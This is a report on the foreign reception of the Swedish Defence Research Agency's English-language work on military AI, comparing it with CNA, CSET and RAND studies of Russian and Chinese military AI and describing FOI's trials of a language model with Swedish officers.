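# The international reception of the Swedish Defence Research Agency's reports on military AI

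## What is FOI, and what has it published in English on military AI?

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, from its Swedish name, Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut) is a government agency that does research for Sweden's "total defence", its combined military and civil preparations for war. It began work on 1 January 2001, when its founding ordinance, *Förordning med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (Svensk författningssamling, 2000), replaced the rules of two institutes dating from the 1940s, one for defence research in general and one for aeronautics. The merged agency started with about 1,300 staff. Cuts reduced this to around 1,000 by 2007, and in 2019 FOI employed 983 people on a budget of about 1.25 billion kronor.

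FOI answers to the Ministry of Defence, whereas an American federally funded research and development center is run by an independent organisation and gets most of its money from a government sponsor. Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (2024), the instruction in force since January 2025, requires FOI to report continuously to the ministry on its security-policy research, and the ministry sets the detailed direction of that research. The instruction does not extend this direction to the conclusions, and it requires FOI to observe integrity and scientific quality. FOI must also try to spread its results to society.

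Clients choose the subject and pay for much of FOI's research. The client is usually the ministry or the Swedish Armed Forces, and Finlan (2023) notes in *A Fertile Soil for AI* that the researchers are usually civilians. The state also funds the agency directly, through a separate line in the defence part of the government's budget bill for 2026 (Regeringen, *Utgiftsområde 6 Försvar och samhällets krisberedskap*, 2025). That funding is growing. In *Government budget allocations for R&D 2026*, Statistics Sweden reports a 10.6 per cent rise in state research money for industrial production and technology, and attributes it mainly to larger appropriations for FOI.

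FOI publishes in both Swedish and English, and a report's number doesn't indicate its language. FOI-R--4947--SE, a review of AI in cyberattacks, is in English, while FOI-R--5045--SE, on AI in military medicine, is in Swedish with an English abstract. Readers who don't know Swedish can therefore read several substantial studies of Russia and China but miss a good deal of the engineering work on AI. For example, Johan Schubert's 2017 report on AI for military decision support and a 2019 report by Farzad Kamrani and colleagues on teaching simulated soldiers to behave realistically by imitation are both in Swedish.

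### Reports about AI itself

*Artificial Intelligence – Opportunities and Challenges for Sweden's National Security* (2019), by Christer Andersson, Tove Gustavi and Maja Karasalo, is the English FOI paper that deals most directly with AI and national security. It is an offprint from the eighth volume of FOI's *Strategic Outlook*. Finlan, a professor at the Swedish Defence University, quotes it at some length in his study of Swedish defence AI. He cites it as FOI Memo 6869, without naming a client.

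Andersson, Gustavi and Karasalo describe current conflicts as combining conventional fighting with cyberattacks and propaganda campaigns on social media. To keep track of such a conflict, a military has to analyse large volumes of data from very different domains. AI can classify this data and find patterns in it quickly, so they expect the largest gains in sensor data processing and intelligence analysis.

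The three researchers' case for using AI with sensors is specific to Sweden. The country is large and parts of it are nearly empty, and they describe surveillance of that territory as a long-standing problem for the Armed Forces. Software that sorts radar and sonar signals would let a small force watch more of it and let commanders decide faster. The researchers go further on intelligence, arguing that analysts could combine traditional intelligence data with material from the open web and use AI to spot unexpected events, or "black swans".

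This last claim is harder to accept than the rest, because pattern-finding software learns from past data, and a black swan is by definition an event that past data represent badly. Such software can usefully flag departures from the normal, but somebody still has to judge which ones matter. The surveillance argument is easier to accept because it depends only on a machine sorting familiar kinds of signal faster than a person can.

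FOI's other English work on AI is more technical. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Linus Luotsinen, Daniel Oskarsson, Peter Svenmarck and Ulrika Wickenberg Bolin examine techniques for showing people why a deep neural network (the layered, trained software behind most current AI) produced a given output. They think this matters because military AI may have, in the words Finlan quotes, "a deep impact on human lives". They apply this concern both to drones and autonomous weapons at the tactical level and to the long-term choices of generals and politicians. In 2018, Schubert and Svenmarck, with Joel Brynielsson and Matthias Nilsson, presented a paper on AI for command-and-control decisions at a symposium in Florida.

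FOI's cyber review is narrower and covers what AI can do at each stage of a cyberattack. It surveys techniques from published research, concentrating on work done from the attacker's perspective. This makes it relevant to what a hostile state might do, though it does not assess any particular country's forces.

A later report, *Introduction to Multimodal Models*, deals with neural networks that take in text, images and sound together. FOI's researchers wrote it to give an overview of the latest research, according to IT-Branschen's *Ethical challenge with multimodal AI for military use*. The trade press gives the report an English title, but the text may not be in English. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI highlights AI's opportunities and challenges*, the report argues that commercial products often lead to military ones, so armed forces need to build moral considerations into the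 systems they develop. Tjörnhammar, speaking for the work, warned that people make fewer moral decisions as machines take over more of the decision chain.

FOI has also tested a language model as a planning aid in trials commissioned by the Swedish Armed Forces, according to Nordic Defence Sector. AI is the main subject of all this work, nearly all of which concerns either the technology in general or Sweden's own use of it. FOI's work on Russian and Chinese military AI appears in its country studies, where AI is one topic among many.

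### Russia

FOI has long published studies of the Russian armed forces. Its best-known series, *Russian Military Capability in a Ten-Year Perspective*, goes back to 1999 and reached its ninth edition in December 2019, as FOI announced in *Expect Russia to continue throwing its military weight around* (2019). The method is open-source analysis, which draws on public material such as official statements, journals, procurement notices and press reports. In an earlier English study of Russia, FOI describes its sources this way and thanks outside specialists, including Julian Cooper and Tor Bukkvoll, for reading chapters in draft.

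Much of this work comes from FOI's Russia and Eurasia Studies Programme, which supplies analyses to the Swedish ministry. In an English report from the programme on Russian electronic warfare, for example, Jonas Kjellén examines organisational change and industrial policy as well as new jamming systems, and asks whether Russia has just become more willing to use what it has.

Johan Engvall's *Russia's Military R&D Infrastructure – A Primer* (2021) takes the same wide view of Russian military research. Engvall, a deputy research director at FOI, wrote it for the Ministry of Defence and explained its findings in an interview with Europe Diplomatic Magazine. He counts about 600 organisations in three groups: research institutes, which do applied military research; design bureaus, which turn the results into prototypes; and "scientific production organisations", which combine research with their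 own factories and are meant to narrow the gap between the laboratory and the production line. Since the 2000s the Russian leadership has brought many of the institutes and design bureaus into large state-controlled holding companies.

The cost of all this is hard to establish because Russia has classified a growing share of its defence budget. Engvall estimates that at least a tenth of the budget goes to applied research for defence.

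Engvall most stresses the state's control over both civilian and military research. Private firms and markets play a much smaller part than in the West. He senses a belief within the system that nothing will get made unless the state orders it, and he thinks this makes the system fairly rigid. The primer mainly describes who does what, and he cautions that it is not a full assessment of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

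Engvall sorts Russian military research into seven main areas, roughly the categories Russia has used since Soviet times. Robotics and AI are newer priorities that cut across these areas. Both need a lot of basic research, and the Russian state has put money into it. It has also been building a military research complex on the Black Sea coast.

Engvall writes that Russia has tested several robotic systems and some AI applications in combat in Syria and Ukraine and then developed them further, which makes combat a stage of the research process. He thinks this may partly make up for a shortage of resources. (He was writing before the full-scale invasion of 2022, so "Ukraine" here means the war in the Donbas.) But Russia also wants to do everything from basic research to production at home, partly because sanctions make some technologies hard to import, and he sees its lagging electronics industry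 as a weakness.

In the interview, Engvall also discusses the Russian government's wish for defence companies to sell more to civilians. The government expects military orders to level off or fall, so it wants civilian goods to make up 30 per cent of these companies' products by the mid-2020s and 50 per cent by 2030. Engvall doubts that much technology will move from the military side to the civilian one, because secrecy stands in the way. He does not fully draw out what this means for AI. FOI's own account of multimodal models describes useful AI technology moving from commercial products to military ones. If that is right, a country where private firms play little part has a handicap in AI that sales targets for defence companies will not remove.

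Engvall also spoke in the interview about a second study, on Russian technology development, which he was then working on with two colleagues. His remarks on Russia's priorities belong to that study, not to the primer. He said that Russia cannot match American or Chinese resources, so it has to choose, and that it has chosen AI and hypersonic systems above all. He also said it had narrowed its gap in drones and had several projects for autonomous underwater vehicles and unmanned tanks.

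By 2026, when FOI published a report on Russian military thinking, the war in Ukraine had shifted the discussion. Nordic Defence Sector, a trade news site, described the report alongside a study by Oscar Jonsson for the NATO Defense College, the alliance's school for officers and officials. Both focus on the "transparent battlefield", where drones and space-based sensors now make it impossible to hide a concentration of troops.

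FOI's researchers find that this has produced a "positional stalemate", in which ground forces can no longer manoeuvre. Russian officers disagree about how to break it. Traditionalists want to keep the emphasis on mass and firepower, while others want smaller and lighter units. One result is a new branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. The researchers call the conflict a "transitional war" that has exposed structural weaknesses in the Russian forces and made them adapt.

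Much of the report covers subjects other than new technology on land, including the navy and nuclear weapons. The Russian navy still sees itself as the navy of a great maritime power, with long-range cruise missiles as a non-nuclear deterrent. Russian security policy still rests mainly on nuclear weapons. Russian strategists are discussing how to make the West fear these weapons again, since nuclear threats during the war did not fully deter Western support for Ukraine.

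FOI and Jonsson agree that Russia hopes to use technology to make manoeuvre possible again, but the specific point about AI comes from Jonsson alone. He describes a Russian effort to copy Ukraine's networked way of fighting by linking conventional weapons to faster command systems and AI to strike targets deep behind the front. Nothing in the news account indicates that either publication drew on the other.

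FOI's report on drones in ground combat is slightly more relevant to AI. According to Nordic Defence Sector, it forecast that both sides would use autonomous targeting on a larger scale from the autumn of 2025.

### China

FOI's English reports on China deal with military AI less directly. Two of them are general. *When the People's Republic turns 100* assesses China's development and foreign relations. It was the starting point for a meeting of Swedish China researchers in September 2025, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Dialogue among Swedish research organisations on China* (2026). The other is a 2024 report on China's ambitions as a global power. Its co-author Anca Agachi is a fellow of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which announced the work in *Agachi's report for Swedish Defense Research Agency* (2024).

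*Innovation Capacity in the People's Republic of China*, by Frida Edvardsson Lampinen and Anders Schröder, is closer to the subject of military AI. It reviews published attempts to assess Chinese innovation and examines the leadership's strategic ambitions for science and technology. FOI paid for the study with money from its Ministry of Defence appropriation for following emerging technologies.

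FOI's *Viktiga aspekter av Kinas innovationskraft missas* ("Important aspects of China's innovative power are missed") starts from a reversal in Western opinion. Until about ten years ago, nearly everyone agreed that China could not really innovate, largely because the Communist Party's rule was authoritarian. Now many call it a scientific superpower. Chinese researchers publish far more than they did, and Chinese companies file far more patents. Edvardsson Lampinen thinks this leaves open the main question of whether China got there because of authoritarian rule or in spite of it.

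The two analysts object that the newer view counts papers and patents, which measure invention. Innovation, as they use the word, also includes how people use an invention and its later effect in a market or workplace, which are much harder to quantify. A comparison based on patent counts can therefore be accurate and still miss what innovation is in practice. They want qualitative research alongside the figures.

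Schröder illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, gets an advanced AI system from domestic researchers and rushes it into service. The troops lack proper training, and their leaders want immediate results. This could lead to uncertainty, parallel systems and a less effective military. The case shows well why the number of AI papers is a poor measure of fighting power. But Schröder names no system or unit, so the example isn't evidence of what has happened in the PLA.

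The rest of their argument is about politics. Xi Jinping's goals for technology are partly a response to history, as the Party blames China's "national humiliation" in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries largely on scientific and technological weakness. It wants China to be self-reliant and foreign companies and institutions to depend on Chinese inventions. Schröder sees a problem with the timing, because China still needs foreign partners, but its aggressive acquisition of technology has led Western countries to block takeovers and turn away visiting researchers. Edvardsson Lampinen adds that Party regulation limits how much China benefits from its huge domestic market and entrepreneurial firms. She notes that some observers think political pressure pushes those firms towards invention for its own sake.

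FOI's framework for studying Chinese military power would be the natural one to use for studying such questions about the PLA itself. It too came out of a task from the Ministry of Defence. Nordic Defence Sector reported on it shortly after a military parade in Beijing, apparently the one in September 2025. The framework's three parts together cover material resources, doctrine, strategic objectives and organisational conditions. FOI intends to use it for future studies of China, and analysts could also apply it to other countries.

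According to the first, broad results, China's military has quickly changed from an underfunded force with outdated equipment to a modern one with advanced systems, but its troops lack combat experience and FOI rates their ability to work with other countries' forces as limited. Christopher Weidacher Hsiung, one of the researchers, says that counting tanks is not enough. Edvardsson Lampinen and Schröder make a similar point about patents. He and his colleagues want to know how China sees its surroundings, which threats it identifies and how its military deals with its own weaknesses. Oscar Almén, who leads the research, presents it as a complement to a field that Americans dominate. AI does not appear in the published account of the framework.

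### The missing report on Russian or Chinese military AI

Searches by title, author and subject found no English FOI report devoted wholly to Russian military AI, Chinese military AI or "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its operations and strategy. The searches did not cover FOI's own catalogue, so they could have missed a report that no outside page mentions.

The most likely candidate for a study specifically about Russian military AI is the follow-up that Engvall described, since he put so much weight on AI when discussing it, but the same searches found no published version. There is no obvious candidate yet for China, though the framework leaves room for one. For now, a foreign document that cites FOI's English work on either country's military AI is probably citing a study with a broader subject.

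## Who outside Sweden cites these reports, and for what?

The clearest foreign use of FOI's work on AI is in Finlan's study of defence AI in Sweden, published in Hamburg in 2023. He relies on four FOI reports, all about AI. Specialists on the Russian and Chinese armed forces seem to use FOI much less. Of four studies of military AI in those countries, only one cites an FOI report, for a point about Russian war planning.

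Two of the four, *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk 2023), on Russia, and *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee 2023), on China, appeared in the same Hamburg series as Finlan's study. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola 2025) compares military thinking in the two countries. Nadibaidze (2022) wrote *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia. The check covered the complete reference lists of all these studies except Nadibaidze's, for which it covered the first 28 notes.

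In the table, a citation counts as substantive if the author relies on the FOI report for a specific finding rather than listing it as background. The table also includes Zysk's 2020 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*.

| Study | FOI report cited | Claim it supports | Substantive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlan, on Sweden | *Artificial Intelligence – Opportunities and Challenges for Sweden's National Security* (2019) | AI suits sensor data and intelligence analysis, and could help Sweden watch its territory | Yes |
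| Finlan, on Sweden | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) | Military users need to understand what an AI system is doing | Yes |
| Finlan, on Sweden | Schubert's report on decision support (2017) | Swedish defence researchers were studying AI in the 1980s | Yes, on a minor point |
| Finlan, on Sweden | Kamrani and colleagues' report on simulated soldiers (2019) | AI could make simulated enemies more realistic | Yes, on a minor point |
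| Puranen and Kukkola, on Russia and China | Norberg, *Training for War* (2018) | Russia kept preparing for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence | Yes, but not about AI |
| Zysk's 2020 article, on Russia | *Bursting the Bubble* (2019) | Not established; the report is in the bibliography | Not established |
| Zysk, on Russia | None | – | – |
| Lee, on China | None | – | – |
| Nadibaidze, on Russia | None in notes 1–28 | – | – |

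The check did not cover several other major studies, any of which may cite FOI. These are *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), a survey from the American research organisation CNA; a 2021 collection from Chatham House in London; and more recent work from the American think tanks CNAS, CSET, RAND and CSIS.

### Finlan's use of FOI

The Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University, the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, published Finlan's study, which put FOI's work in front of German military readers. But Finlan writes from the Swedish Defence University, which he describes as the Swedish armed forces' own university. His citation of FOI is therefore weaker evidence of the agency's standing abroad than the place of publication suggests.

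Finlan relies most on the 2019 paper in which Andersson, Gustavi and Karasalo recommend AI for sensor data and intelligence analysis. He accepts their recommendation and adds arguments of his own. One of them is that Russia's hypersonic weapons fly so fast that commanders have very little time to respond, and faster analysis of sensor signals would give them more time. He supports the link to hypersonic weapons with an earlier article of his.

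Finlan writes that intelligence analysts have so much data that they may fail to connect the signs of another 9/11 or Pearl Harbor. He quotes FOI's "black swan" proposal, which was to use AI to warn of unexpected events, and then turns to a missile strike in Ukraine that hit Russian soldiers whose internet activity had given away their position. That strike used online data to find a target, which is quite different from what FOI's researchers proposed.

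The paper's point about surveillance matters most to his argument about Sweden, and he repeats it in his executive summary. He suggests that the difficulty of watching so much territory may explain the plans of the Swedish Air Force, the only service that lists AI among its future capabilities. The Air Force wants to start with a unit that uses AI to support intelligence analysis.

Finlan also calls the FOI paper "influential", but he does not show whom it influenced. The Air Force's plan fits FOI's advice, and so does a product from the Swedish defence company Saab that combines data from many kinds of sensors. But Finlan cites no document in which the Air Force or Saab refers to FOI.

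Another of Finlan's comparisons suggests that FOI's influence is limited even in Sweden. The Armed Forces' 2022 study of their long-term needs mentions AI for autonomous platforms and intelligence support, while FOI sees many more uses. Finlan thinks the military is mainly interested in weapons and not in managing information, though he considers managing information more attainable. He also points out that the military directs FOI's research, so FOI can suggest ideas but does not decide what happens to them.

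The other three reports support narrower points. He uses *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* to argue that soldiers must train alongside AI systems before they can trust them. He takes a piece of history from Schubert's report and an idea for better training exercises from the one by Kamrani and colleagues. Both reports are in Swedish, so few foreign authors could have read them. He also treats the 2018 conference paper by Schubert and others as FOI work, and cites it when discussing AI for planning and command.

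Finlan calls FOI Sweden's "lead organization" for defence AI because it has worked on the subject for a long time and produced by far the most reports. He also stresses its central position, with a broad remit and close ties to the forces that will use its results, whereas in many other countries several research agencies compete for government money. He expects ideas to spread quickly through the Swedish forces because they are small, with 14,600 people by his count, and train officers from different services together from the start. However, he gives no example of an AI idea that spread this way. If FOI leads partly because it has few domestic rivals, its lead is weak evidence of how it ranks among analysts of Russia and China.

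### Studies of Russia and China

The Hamburg series allows a fairly direct comparison because its studies of Sweden, Russia and China came out in the same year. The Sweden study cites four FOI reports, and the other two cite none.

Zysk did cite think-tank research, including two reports from CNA, one from CSET (a think tank at Georgetown University), Nadibaidze's study and chapters from the Chatham House collection. Language was not the obstacle either, since she cites a Swedish-language article by Jörgen Elfving on Russian unmanned vehicles. She also knew of FOI. Her 2023 list confirms that she wrote the 2020 article, whose bibliography includes FOI's *Bursting the Bubble*, a report on Russian missiles and air defences in the Baltic region, not on AI.

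FOI's most relevant report, Engvall's 2021 primer on Russian military research, was available to Zysk, who was still consulting sources in February 2023. But she had written a chapter on the subject herself for the Chatham House collection, so she may have had little use for an introduction to it.

Lee relies heavily on CSET for an estimate of the PLA's yearly spending on AI (US$1.6–2.7 billion) and a review of 343 procurement contracts. He also cites RAND, CNA and many Chinese-language sources. He takes his figure for China's spending on military research outside its official budget, about US$25 billion in 2019, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

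In these cases Lee needed a figure, and CSET or SIPRI had produced one. FOI's English-language work on China is more qualitative, so an author like Lee probably finds less in it to cite. Some of it was also published too late for him to use, including the 2024 report on China's global ambitions and the framework for studying Chinese military power.

In the opening part of her study, Nadibaidze also draws on Nordic research, citing SIPRI on Russian military spending and a Danish book on the Russian armed forces.

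Puranen and Kukkola, of the Finnish National Defence University, cite FOI in a comparison of how Russian and Chinese military writers expect AI to change war. They conclude that the two views are similar, but that the Russians mostly treat AI as an important new tool, while the Chinese expect it to transform war itself.

The paper's only FOI source is Norberg's *Training for War*, a study of Russia's largest military exercises. The paper cites it, together with a Finnish study, to warn that Russian theory and practice differ. It argues that whatever military writers imagined, Russian forces kept preparing for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence through the 2010s and 2020s. Norberg's book dates from 2018, so it can support only the earlier part of that claim. The citation is still useful because most of the paper's evidence comes from journals and books, which are a better guide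 to what officers think than to what the forces do.

Puranen and Kukkola also name ten works on Russian and Chinese military AI, and FOI published none of them. Two are from RAND, and the rest come from other think tanks, academic journals and book publishers. One would expect this if FOI has never published an English report devoted to the subject.

### Why these authors may not need FOI

FOI's main points about Russian military AI are also available elsewhere. Engvall, for example, remarks that Russia has to choose its priorities because it has fewer resources than its rivals. Puranen and Kukkola discuss a closely related idea, that Russia may see AI as a cheap way to offset Western strengths, and cite Zysk, Kukkola's own earlier work and a French think tank. Nadibaidze found a similar argument in a Russian military newspaper from 2019, that a country with less money should focus on a few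 key technologies.

None of them could have cited Engvall's version from an FOI report, because it is part of his follow-up study, which is apparently unpublished. FOI may have received fewer citations here because it lacks a dedicated report.

In the same year as Engvall, Edmonds and colleagues also noted the small role of private firms in Russian AI, and warned that the neglect of private initiative could hold the country back.

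Puranen and Kukkola searched a database of Russian military periodicals covering January 2014 to October 2024 and collected Chinese texts from the same period. FOI's country studies probably draw on much of the same public material. An author who can read a Russian general's article has no reason to cite FOI for what the general wrote, but would cite it for something the originals don't offer, as Puranen and Kukkola did with Norberg's work on exercises.

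A missing citation is poor evidence about a report's quality, and it cannot show that an author never read the report. But Zysk and Lee wrote full-length studies of Russian and Chinese military AI without citing FOI, so not every specialist has to address FOI's work yet.

### Governments, parliaments and the press

A citation in an official document would be better evidence of influence on policy than one in an academic study. The check did not cover documents from the US Congressional Research Service, the British and European parliaments or NATO, so it is unclear whether any of them cites FOI's AI work. It also left out foreign press coverage of FOI's 2019 warning about a Chinese satellite station in Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. That analysis of China may well have attracted more attention abroad than FOI's work on AI.

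FOI's broader reports have had some publicity abroad, such as Engvall's interview and the Atlantic Council's notice about a report by one of its own fellows. Neither example shows an outsider relying on FOI's findings.

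## How does FOI compare with CNA, CSET and RAND?

CNA, CSET and RAND have each published a study devoted to Russian or Chinese military AI. FOI apparently hasn't, at least in English, so the three American bodies are ahead on that subject. FOI's strength is practical work with the Swedish armed forces. It advises them directly, and their officers try out its AI tools. FOI has also long studied Russia, though CNA specialises in Russia too.

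The table sets FOI's work beside the most relevant study from each of the others.

| | FOI | CNA (2021) | CSET (February 2026) | RAND (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Swedish Ministry of Defence and Armed Forces | The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Part of Georgetown University | RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts |
| Subject | Russia and China broadly; AI for Sweden's own use | Civilian and military AI in Russia | The AI that the PLA wants to buy | What PLA authors want from AI |
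| Sources | Public material; trials with Swedish officers | Russian laws, official statements, journals and news | More than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals | More than 100 articles from journals and news media |
| Method | Qualitative country studies; surveys and observation in trials | A year of newsletters, then a full report | Filtering by keyword and language model, then reading | Literature review by theme |
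| Main audience | Swedish ministry and Armed Forces | US Department of Defense | US policymakers and defence planners | Policymakers and defence analysts |

The table leaves out size because a search found no current staff or budget figures for the three American bodies, and the latest firm figures for FOI date from 2019. The Swedish budget gives only a rough sense of scale because its research figure covers more than FOI. According to SCB (Statistics Sweden), research accounts for 2.8 billion kronor of the state's spending on defence and crisis preparedness in 2026. That sum would be 6.4 billion if research still had its 2016 share of this spending.

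The search found no think-tank ranking or expert survey that places FOI, on AI or any other subject, so there is no basis for putting its general reputation above or below that of CNA, CSET or RAND.

### CNA on Russia

CNA resembles FOI more than CSET or RAND does. *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (Bendett 2021) describes CNA as a federally funded research and development center that serves the US Department of the Navy and other defence agencies. Its Russia programme studies military technology, the defence industry and how Russian leaders think about risk and escalation, and FOI covers much the same topics. But CNA also studied Russian AI as a separate subject, with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for AI, as a client.

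Edmonds and colleagues spent a year on the project. They began with more than twenty fortnightly newsletters, which followed Russian technology news and profiled military projects and organisations. These helped them work out how companies, ministries and military institutes were connected and which areas needed more research. The final report runs to more than 220 pages, with an appendix on Russian military systems that involve AI or autonomy.

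All this rests on Russian-language public sources, and their quality varies by topic. The chapter on government could draw on many official documents, while the military chapter relied more on news reports. Edmonds and colleagues also warn that many people who speak and write about AI don't really understand it. CNA's own centre for autonomy and AI helped them judge the technical claims, but they did not attempt a technical review.

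They found a shortage of AI specialists in Russia, partly because trained people leave for better-paid work abroad. Some Russians also worry that the field's heavy dependence on federal money discourages risk-taking. Russia had substantial technology agreements with China and South Korea, through Huawei and Samsung, but few other comparably important partners.

Russian officers and officials broadly agreed that AI was essential to the future of the armed forces. They were most interested in autonomy and in managing information so that commanders could decide faster. The most common view was that a human operator had to stay involved in decisions, but others thought full autonomy was inevitable, partly because of what they believed the United States was planning. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that Russia may not drive AI innovation itself but prioritizes investing in AI and exploiting it.

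CNA is the better source on which Russian AI systems exist, while Engvall's primer for FOI is more useful on the research system that has to produce them.

Both works predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Edmonds and colleagues at CNA published a retrospective in September 2022, and FOI has since written about drones in the war and, in 2026, about Russian military thinking. FOI's later work is therefore more useful on how the war has changed Russian ideas, although AI is a small part of it.

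### CSET and RAND on China

American researchers had studied the PLA's writing on AI for several years before 2026. CNA's Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) used articles by Chinese writers to explain the PLA's idea of "intelligent warfare". CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the obstacles Chinese defence experts saw.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses a different kind of evidence, requests for proposals in which the PLA invites companies to bid for a defined piece of work. The PLA publishes some of these requests, and the study examines ones from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI language model to pick out the requests related to AI from a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the documents into English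 and extracted project details, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand.

This left more than 9,000 documents. The researchers read a large part of them, looking for requests about command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Their definition of "AI-related" includes data labelling and hardware that might run AI, so the total is not a count of AI systems.

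Some of the requests were surprisingly specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio and images, built from public material in at least ten languages. Many concerned tracking ships and submarines, which Probasco and colleagues see as an attempt to counter American strengths at sea. Others were for tools to track satellites and for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

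Most of the PLA's requests had small budgets, and it often wanted results within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was experimenting and trying to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. But many requests were open only to firms that had operated for at least three years, which excluded some newcomers.

A request shows what one part of the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues say they don't know whether the projects worked or entered service. They did not count requests by technique or task, because many were too vague or covered several at once. It was sometimes hard to tell whether an "algorithm" for space involved AI or just orbital mechanics. The documents are also no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to them because they are sensitive. Outsiders have to contact CSET to check a quotation.

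RAND's study is closer to the older work on Chinese military writing. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. It draws on 16 journals, some published by PLA-affiliated bodies and others that often carry work by PLA researchers, and on keyword searches of the military newspaper *PLA Daily* and state television. RAND started the project itself, without a government client, and states that its donors have no influence over its findings.

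Wang and colleagues added journals to their list as they went. They consider the list representative partly because the research in it matches the PLA's declared goals. This is a weak test, since public journals could match those goals and still leave out most of the secret work. For many articles they could read only an abstract or summary, and they could not judge which articles mattered most.

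Most of the research they found was about the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA authors want AI to speed up these steps, combine information from land, sea, air and space, and coordinate swarms of drones. They also want better data links, because the rest depends on them. Researchers write less about logistics, but official media cover it often, describing military units that use AI to manage warehouses.

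Wang and colleagues found such practical examples for logistics and training, but only concepts for faster battlefield decisions and cooperating drones. That finding may already be out of date. They also cite a state television programme from January 2026, after their review period, in which researchers at a PLA university tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones.

PLA authors are fairly open about the difficulties. They lack real-world data for underwater operations and air combat, and they worry that officers don't understand AI well enough to use it. Some fear "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the software shows them. But Wang and colleagues found little about escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control. They can't tell whether PLA researchers neglect these subjects, leave them to civilians or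 discuss them in secret.

The two studies are more convincing together, because journal articles show what interests researchers, while requests for proposals show what the PLA was prepared to pay for. Both studies point to an interest in faster decisions, combined sensor data and the control of many drones. Neither can show how well the PLA would use these capabilities in a war.

The short deadlines that CSET found and the worries about training that RAND found also lend plausibility to Schröder's hypothetical case, in which the PLA rushes an AI system to untrained troops. However, a quickly built prototype is still far from a system in general use. CSET and RAND are better placed than FOI to examine the case, which FOI proposed, because they have the relevant documents.

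The American bodies also build on each other's work. Wang and colleagues cite CSET on PLA contracts, and the first 42 notes of the CSET study cite four RAND reports but nothing by FOI. The CSET study ends with advice for the US government, including a warning against relaxing export controls on AI chips. A Swedish ministry would need different advice, which FOI exists to provide.

### FOI's work with the Swedish forces

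FOI also gives advice outside its published reports. In *Uppdrag om stärkt försvarsinnovation och snabb anpassning* ("Assignment on strengthened defence innovation and rapid adaptation"), the Swedish government told the Armed Forces to set up a single function for innovation, and told FOI and two other agencies to lend it their expertise. The function is meant to bring military units together with companies and foreign partners so that the forces can adapt quickly.

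FOI also contributes to intelligence. In a response to a government inquiry, FOI (2025) agreed that it has leading expertise in several fields that Swedish defence intelligence uses, including technical intelligence. Some of its knowledge of foreign weapons therefore probably reaches Swedish officials without being published. Foreign analysts can't cite that work, and a comparison of public reports can't measure it.

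Like CNA, FOI works for a defence ministry, but it differs clearly from all three American studies in having observed officers using an AI tool. According to Nordic Defence Sector, FOI adapted a language model to the method that Swedish officers use for planning under time pressure (*Planering under tidspress*) and tested it in two studies with 71 participants in total.

The first study took place on a training programme for specialist officers in Halmstad. The second was part of an army tactics course at the Combat Arms School in Skövde. The researchers used surveys, observation and group interviews.

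Many of the officers had high expectations, and the tool met some of them. It was particularly good at quickly searching and summarising long texts, such as orders, manuals and regulations. Several participants also liked having something to try out ideas on.

Participants found it hard to write effective instructions for the model, and many felt that checking its answers took too long. This is a serious problem for a tool meant to help people plan in a hurry, because checking can use up the time the summary saved. The model also performed poorly at analysing maps and interpreting images. Zackarias Alenljung, a research engineer at FOI, said that future tools need to be part of a digital command system with access to battlefield sensor data.

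FOI concluded that language models can already support tactical planning, especially at higher levels of command, where there is more to read. The trials support the point about reading, but the claim about higher command is partly an inference, since both groups were on courses and not working in a senior staff. The published account gives officers' opinions of the tool but does not compare plans made with and without it, so it does not show whether the tool helped them plan better or faster.

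The researchers also warned that the commercial language models they had used could put confidential information at risk. They want officers to use such tools to supplement the planning process and to keep making the decisions themselves.

FOI has run other practical studies of this kind. One used wargames to examine how autonomous systems, including unmanned vehicles, affect military command, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI Evaluates Autonomous Systems in Wargames*. Another, published in June 2026, dealt with virtual reality and generative AI in training. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the researchers compared cadets trained in virtual ship simulators with cadets trained in real surroundings. The comparison group makes this design stronger than asking users for their opinions.

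These trials could also interest people who study foreign armies. Wang and colleagues cite an instructor at a Chinese army college who argues that officers must learn to ask AI the right questions and understand its limits. FOI observed that Swedish officers had much the same difficulty. Its results give analysts some idea of what to look for when the PLA announces a new planning tool, though they can't show how Chinese officers would perform. No published account indicates that FOI's own China or Russia specialists have used the trials in this way.

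## What criticism has FOI's analysis met, and how well has it held up?

The research for this report found no published criticism of FOI's AI reports, but it did not include a specific search for it, so some may exist. The criticism it did find concerns FOI's wider work on Russia. In 2019 outside analysts argued that FOI had underrated Russian air defences. In 2022 three FOI analysts wrote that they, like most of their field, had overrated the Russian armed forces as a whole.

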